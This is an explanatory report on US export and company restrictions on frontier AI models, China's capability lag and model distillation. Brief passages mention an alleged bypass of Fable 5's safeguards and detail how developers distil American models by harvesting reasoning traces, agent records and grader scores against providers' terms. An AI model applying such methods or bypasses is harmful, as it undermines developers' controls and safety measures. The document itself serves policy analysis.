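# How China might respond to US restrictions on frontier AI models, and whether it is as exposed as the United States

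## What has the United States restricted, and who is cut off?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make many of them, and since 2025 those companies and the US government have restricted who may use them. They say they are worried about cyberattacks, espionage and competitors copying American models, and China figures in all three. China has developers of rival models and its own export controls, so it can respond in several ways. Which responses make sense depends on what the US government and the companies have restricted, and for whom. The most dramatic measure so far, a government order of June 2026, took two models away from every customer in the world but cut off very few authorized users in China.

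### How a model reaches a foreign user

A hypothetical software company in Hangzhou, with a subsidiary in Singapore, wants an American model to help its programmers. Its access depends first on how the developer distributes the model. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and some developers publish them. The Hangzhou company can download such an open-weight model, run it on its own machines, and keep it regardless of what the US government or the developer later decides.

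The most capable American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which other software sends requests to the model. Because every request goes to an American company's server, the developer can refuse an account, cancel it later, or switch the model off for everybody.

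An export control is a legal rule that forbids or requires a license for the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls under the Export Administration Regulations, which were written with things that move in mind, such as a crate of chips or a file of designs. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that with a closed model, access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays at home. Much of what keeps the Hangzhou company out is therefore contract terms, and export law plays only a minor part.

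### Company terms

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, does not permit their use in China, but Chinese companies kept using them, often through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a notice Anthropic published on 4 September that year, prohibits this. Anthropic now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where its products are not permitted, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places, so a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore is excluded. A Singaporean firm with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder would fall below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it under the wording about control.

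Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. The second was that a subsidiary with access could use Claude to build products for the Chinese military, or train a competing model on Claude's answers (distillation). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. This slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China. The new part was the ownership test, which applies to Chinese companies even when they operate abroad.

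OpenAI and Google, by contrast, confirmed to the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that they had supplied advanced models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), the sales were legal even though all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The list does not by itself ban selling them subscriptions.

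InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) also carried the two companies' explanations. OpenAI told the newspaper that it offers no direct access in China but lets Chinese-owned organisations use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. The month before, it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the US government. Google said its AI products are available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and conceded that limits based on geography alone are easy to get around. Anthropic, which has the strictest rule of the three, admitted that it struggles to enforce it; in early July it had begun to close off the routes users were taking to evade it. These are the companies' own accounts of their conduct, and they do not include how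 many Chinese users get through.

### Selective release

Some models are off limits to nearly everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a tier it calls Mythos-class, and judged it too dangerous for general sale because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered it only to organisations it invited into a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. NDTV Profit (2026) also lists the US government.

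The Hangzhou company is not part of Glasswing, but neither is almost every bank in Ohio and hospital in Portugal. Selective release excludes China as a by-product of excluding most of the world. But only organizations with access can search their own software for flaws with the strongest tool available, and the companies known to have it are mostly American.

In June Anthropic split the tier into two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that passed requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to Glasswing partners.

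### The order of 12 June 2026

The Trump administration had until then preferred light regulation. On 2 June the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order applied both inside and outside the United States, to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and to organisations incorporated abroad. It made no exception for Anthropic's foreign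 staff, some of whom might have been working on the models.

Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A payment card and an internet address are weak evidence of citizenship. Many customers also reach a model through software that another company has built on the API, so Anthropic may have no direct contact with them. Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

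Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company replied that it had received only verbal evidence of the alleged bypass, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could do what it had supposedly unlocked. It argued that a rule requiring recalls on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Two days before the letter, Anthropic had publicly called for the government to be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent procedure, and the directive had neither.

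The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the order was a last resort. The public record does not show who was right about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since said that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is also the company's own claim.

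The United States eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. Mythos 5 was again available only to chosen partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

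Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners before any wider launch. The administration issued no public order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly about the process but complied. Such a request leaves a court or foreign government less to examine than a licence requirement does, but while it lasts, it affects customers abroad in much the same way.

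### Was it an export at all?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send confidentially to a single company to impose a licence requirement without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

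The target was also new. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, called this the first time that the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) slightly more cautiously described it as the first known use against a particular frontier model. The words "enforced" and "access" matter because the Biden administration had already put the weights of certain models on the control list in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. (Rozenshtein places the rule's end at the very start of Trump's term, which is too early.) The listing also concerned possession of the weights, which Anthropic's customers never had.

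Whether the order was lawful turns on what Commerce thought Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- **The weights.** They are the easiest fit, since they are a piece of technology that someone could copy and carry off. But a customer on the API never receives them, so a control on weights would reach only foreign employees who handle them.
- **The outputs.** The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattack. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might count. This would justify blocking certain answers; to justify blocking all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.
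- **Use of the running model.** This is what the order seems to have meant, and it is the weakest of the three in law, because export controls have traditionally not applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that using the model may not be a "deemed export". Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody releases the technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Fable users see the model's replies, but not its weights, architecture or code. Commerce could respond that access is as good as a release because a competitor with enough replies can reconstruct part of the model through distillation. The essay points out that a determined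 engineer can also recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

The provisions Commerce cited also fit the order badly. One concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a Canadian student in Boston and a Chinese intelligence officer. The other permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan letter of 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice procedure, what military-intelligence use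 he had in mind, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

On the published arguments, the critics have the better case, at least regarding ordinary users. The strongest evidence comes from the government itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that a company which merely provides computing capacity exports nothing, and that it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to remote use. BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that power. Anthropic still complied on the evening of 12 June because it faced criminal penalties if it refused, and the order stayed in effect for almost three weeks without being tested in court.

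### What the order changed for China

The restriction changed almost nothing for the Hangzhou company. Anthropic's terms already barred users in China, and since September 2025 they had also barred the company's Singapore subsidiary. Neither had ever been offered Mythos 5. The Commerce Department invoked a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but most of the people who lost access were neither Chinese nor Russian.

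Some Chinese users did lose access to Fable 5. A Chinese citizen without US permanent residence who was at a German carmaker or an American university could use it lawfully on 11 June but not on 13 June. The same was true of any such engineer on Anthropic's own staff. Users in China who had evaded Anthropic's checks lost the model along with everyone else. There must have been some, given what the company told the *Financial Times* about enforcement. But they had had the model for three days, and whatever method they had used would still have worked for the older Claude models.

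The foreign customers Anthropic wanted to serve, and the Americans it could not tell apart from them, had the most to lose. Anthropic said its product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### What is in force in December 2026

No publicly known government order now stops a Chinese company from using an American model. An undisclosed one could exist, because "is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of the June letter only because Anthropic announced it. In November BIS extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but that rule governs hardware. The same document formally removed the Biden-era entry for model weights from the control list on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

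The barriers that remain are mostly the companies' own. OpenAI tightened its terms from 20 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), they now explicitly forbid customers to train competing systems on its models' answers. They also require prior approval for services that connect customers directly to an OpenAI model, such as routers and gateways. An app that only uses a model for one of its features does not need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The approval rule makes it harder for the Hangzhou company to get access through a reseller that doesn't check its customers.

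The table shows where the company stands. The entries for OpenAI and Google rest on what the two firms said in July.

| American model | Used from Hangzhou | Used by the Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Yes, by download | Yes, by download |
| Google's closed models | Google named only Hong Kong and Singapore as places of service | Yes, but not for distillation |
| OpenAI's generally available models | No direct access | Yes, where OpenAI can monitor use |
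| Anthropic's generally available models, including Fable 5 | No | No, because of its Chinese owner |
| Mythos 5 | No | No |

Congress has not changed this situation. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Senate proposals described in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) deal with chips, for example through congressional review of licences for sales to China. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Even if the House bill became law, it would extend controls to remote use of technology that is already controlled, and the control list has had no entry for model weights since November. Commerce would have to add one or write another letter.

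Another letter is more likely. It can be written in an afternoon and needs no vote, and Lutnick explicitly kept the option open when he lifted the first. A Chinese company that builds its products on OpenAI's or Google's models through Singapore is therefore acting legally today, but has no assurance that this will still be legal next month.

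## How far behind the best American models are China's?

A Chinese company that loses access to an American model will probably switch to a Chinese one, so how much it loses depends on how much worse the Chinese model is. Measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones at the time of release. The shorter figures come from broad indexes built largely on public tests, and the longest comes from the US government, which keeps some of its tests secret.

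### The developers and their models

Outsiders most often test the models of three specialist AI companies: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first big Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. The other main developers have large businesses outside AI: Alibaba in shopping and cloud computing, Tencent in messaging and games, ByteDance in video (it created TikTok), and Xiaomi in phones and cars.

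| Developer | Model | Released | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2 trillion or more | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 753 billion | Open, after a two-week delay |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | By August 2026 | 2 trillion or more | Alibaba promised in August to publish them |
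| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max Preview | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Tencent | Hy4 and Hy4 flash | November 2026 | 224 billion (Hy4 flash) | Open for Hy4's August preview, promised for Hy4 itself |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to running costs because many of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. V4.1-Flash uses as few as 8 to 16 billion at a time (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*), and Hy4 flash uses 12 billion (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*). Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are the two largest models with known sizes. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba wants to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

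The list dates quickly. Ishtiaque (2026), in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*, counted 16 Chinese releases in September alone, including Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. By late November, Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed its next releases. The table omits ByteDance because its most prominent recent release, Seedance 2.5, generates video, and the comparisons below are of language models.

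In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of one of its top "Max" models, which it had previously sold only as a service. But three months later it put Qwen4-Max Preview behind a monthly subscription, with no stated plan to publish its weights and no scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks on which developers compare models), according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Most of what follows is therefore about open-weight models, which anybody can download and test.

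### Months, points and percentages

Suppose that the best American score on some index rises 14 points a year, and a Chinese model scores 5 points below today's best. The Americans had the Chinese score 5/14 of a year ago, so the Chinese model trails by about 4.3 months. In general:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

If American progress sped up to 28 points a year, the same 5-point gap would be a lag of only 2.1 months. So if American progress is accelerating, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays constant.

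For real models, one can measure the lag directly by looking up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was at least five months. The best American model on general sale when Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, 6.1 points higher. At 14 points a year, that gap converts to 5.2 months, so the two methods agree.

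The gap in points and the lag in time don't always change together, because progress comes in jumps. When an American developer releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag grows week by week until a Chinese model matches it.

A percentage is harder to interpret because it depends almost entirely on the test. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said that the underlying ability of Chinese models was still 20 to 30 per cent short, according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). He did not name a test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 1 per cent lower than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a set of school competition mathematics, 48 per cent lower on translating software from one programming language to another, and 63 per cent lower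 on building attacks from known flaws in a web browser's code. The choice of which tests to average could therefore produce a 25 per cent gap. Converting that figure into time would also require knowing how fast scores were rising.

### General ability

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. Epoch's previous measurement, in October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

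The two new averages, four months and 8 points, seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take almost seven months. Epoch itself likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Uneven progress can produce such a mismatch. The four-month figure measures how long Chinese developers took to reach levels the Americans had already passed, so it does not mean that they will reach today's American level four months from now.

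Epoch's comparison is also between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, but this makes little difference here because Kimi and GLM models had the highest open-weight scores in its data for early 2026. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was far behind at 140.8. Uncertainty about individual scores is a bigger problem. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, at a confidence level of 95 per cent or similar, runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

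Scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them on its own Intelligence Index, gave a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the scores from 17 June and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60.

By late November the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's tests and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap seems to have doubled from 9 points to 18, partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime. Chinese models do worse on some of the new tests, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up, so the best Chinese score seems to have fallen from 51 to 47. Some of the widening is probably real, since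 OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between the two. The article warns that the lag could grow to nine months, but that projection assumes that tighter controls on chips and on distillation will work.

The American government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

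p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. This lets it compare models on tasks of very different difficulty.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

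In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI used somewhat different tests in the two reports, so the drop in the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up.

CAISI belongs to the department that wrote the June order against Anthropic and runs the chip controls, so some readers may distrust its numbers. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for faults. A British evaluation of one skill, hacking, also got results close to CAISI's.

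### Skill at hacking

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was breaking into simulated networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours.

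On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months older, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been Anthropic's strongest model for hacking. AISI's headline estimate of "4 to 7 months" therefore slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. It is still shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

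AISI warned that it had tested only cybersecurity, so the result did not support conclusions about other abilities. It also warned that the result did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, one of the largest AISI had seen. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July, gave a first indication of the gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing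 on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, is much stronger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of 16 October that it matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch's general measure had given a lag of four months. The cyber lag may really be longer, or the two indexes may differ in what they include. On a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch found a lag of about seven months.

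### Reasons the lag may be longer than it looks

Developers can make their models look better by choosing which tests to report and by training on material that resembles well-known tests. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that it was about two months behind American models, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, scoring 90 per cent against 91. It was further behind on PortBench, a software-translation test that CAISI built and keeps secret (44 per cent against 60), and on a largely secret test of abstract reasoning (46 against 63).

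Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These results don't prove that either company trained on the test questions. The secret tests also involve longer and more complicated work, and the models may just be worse at that, which would affect users in much the same way.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across many models, with public benchmarks understating the gap between open and closed ones by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI hosted the models itself, so outside hosting does not explain its result.

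American developers also hold back some of their best models. Anthropic has never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro compares it only with publicly released models. Leaving out Mythos Preview made the American models look considerably weaker at building attacks but hardly changed the comparison in most other areas. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, against 41 for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. They scored 80 and 78 respectively on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on a hacking competition test. American and Chinese companies presumably both have still better models in development, but outsiders can't test them.

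### Reasons it may be shorter

There is little sign that any Chinese company is hiding a model as good as the American ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's index, at 150.2 to Kimi's 151.6. Alibaba has published no scores for Qwen4-Max Preview, so that model could in principle lead the field. But Alibaba is trying to sell subscriptions to it, and companies usually advertise good results for what they sell. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, while it tested their security.

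Price is a better argument. One attempt at AISI's simulated network, using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts are valuable if the user can tell which one succeeded, for example by running a program's tests. They are less useful if the model gets stuck at the same point every time.

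Much of the price advantage also disappears when Chinese models are compared with American models of similar ability instead of expensive flagships. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

Tools can narrow the gap too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8, according to OhmyNews. When both could search the web and run code, Claude scored 63.6 and DeepSeek 63.9. The scores with tools are more relevant to a company that wants answers, though a web search can also find discussions of a public exam. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding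 jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. Yet Tencent, which has an incentive to promote its own model, admits that a gap remains in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks.

The arguments for a longer lag are better supported. Six to eight months is a more believable estimate for difficult work that the developers have not prepared for, while three or four may be fair for routine work. Qian points out in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown China behind throughout the past year, even as Americans kept describing it as catching up or about to win. The lag might be this small partly because Chinese developers depend on American models' outputs.

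### Has China built a Mythos?

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, estimated in June that a Chinese Mythos-class model would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, or by 31 December 2026 if taken literally, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* gives his estimate more loosely as "by early 2027".

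Tang's forecast was less bold than it sounds, because it in effect assumed that the usual lag would hold, though for an unusually large jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so a Chinese equivalent would be due between August and November by AISI's lag of four to seven months, or in December by CAISI's lag of eight. The jump was largest in exploit development, or turning a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill.

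GLM-5.3 is the best evidence in Tang's favour. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's and close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but on the two models that appear in both, Z.ai's scores are only two or three points higher than CAISI's. If GLM-5.3's score is inflated by a similar amount, the model falls a little short of Mythos Preview on this test. Epoch has also confirmed that GLM-5.3 can build real attacks. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet released to users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than what made Mythos Preview famous, because a published fix shows the attacker where the flaw is.

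Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was well behind the American models of the same summer on ExploitGym. Given six hours per task, it succeeded on 130 of 869 tasks, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat both models on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. The scores were 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2, so the test barely separates strong models from weaker ones, which ExploitGym does much better. These are Z.ai's own published numbers.

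In June Zhou's company, 360, presented Tulongfeng, which combines existing models with vulnerability databases and automated tools. Zhou called it "China's version of Mythos". The company said that it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify this. Even if it is true, Tulongfeng is a tool built around weaker models, which is not what Tang forecast.

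As of early December, the forecast is close to coming true in one narrow sense. If Z.ai's figures hold up, a Chinese model may have roughly matched the April version of Mythos at building browser exploits. No independent evaluation described here shows a Chinese model matching that version across cybersecurity as a whole, and Anthropic has since moved on to Mythos 5. But Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months only by further post-training the same base model, so another improvement that large would not have to wait for a new one.

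## How much do Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models?

Developers can make the most use of somebody else's model during post-training, the stage that produced GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, in the run-up to that release Z.ai's researchers had another American company's best model solve hacking exercises so that they could train on the solutions. American companies and agencies accuse at least eight Chinese developers of using this technique, called distillation, without permission.

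The evidence that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, is fairly strong, although outsiders can check little of that evidence. The evidence on how much distillation helps is weaker. It probably contributes a good deal to Chinese post-training and little to pretraining, but no published measurement separates its contribution from the developers' own work.

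### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to become better at repairing software, and can get answers from a stronger model, the teacher. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It collects prompts, for example 100,000 bug reports with the faulty code attached. Requests from its own users are a good source because they show what customers want.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, perhaps several for each prompt.
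3. It throws out the bad answers. It can run a program's tests to see whether a repair works, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or have another model grade an essay.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the developer can see. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90 per cent to "Canberra", 6 per cent to "Sydney" and 4 per cent to everything else. A developer that can see all these numbers can train the student to match them by minimising

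L_full = − Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | c_t) log p_S(v | c_t)

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, t runs over the positions in the text, v runs over the vocabulary, and c_t is the prompt plus everything written before position t. For a given teacher, this loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An API normally returns only text. The developer sees "Canberra" and can do no more than make that word likelier, by minimising

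L_text = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | c_t)

where y_t is the token that the teacher actually wrote. If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to its probabilities, L_text averages out to L_full over many answers. Text alone therefore teaches the same lesson in principle, but with a lot of noise. The developer would need dozens of answers to the same prompt to discover that the teacher gives Sydney about 6 per cent, which is one reason to collect answers in bulk. In practice the developer doesn't want a perfect copy anyway, since the filtering in step 3 removes the teacher's mistakes.

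### Reasoning traces and records of work

If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number, a student model can learn almost nothing from it about how to solve the next problem. But current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This trace shows how the teacher model split up the problem, which approach it abandoned and how it checked the result, and the student can learn from every line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an American industry body, calls such traces a prime target for that reason. American developers usually hide the full trace and show customers a summary or nothing.

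Records of agents at work are valuable for similar reasons. A model repairing a large program opens files, runs tests, reads error messages and changes its plan. A complete record contains dozens of decisions, including recoveries from mistakes. These rarely appear in text on the web because programmers tend to publish only the finished repair.

A student model can also learn from an American model without imitating its text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. In this form of reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, Claude scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

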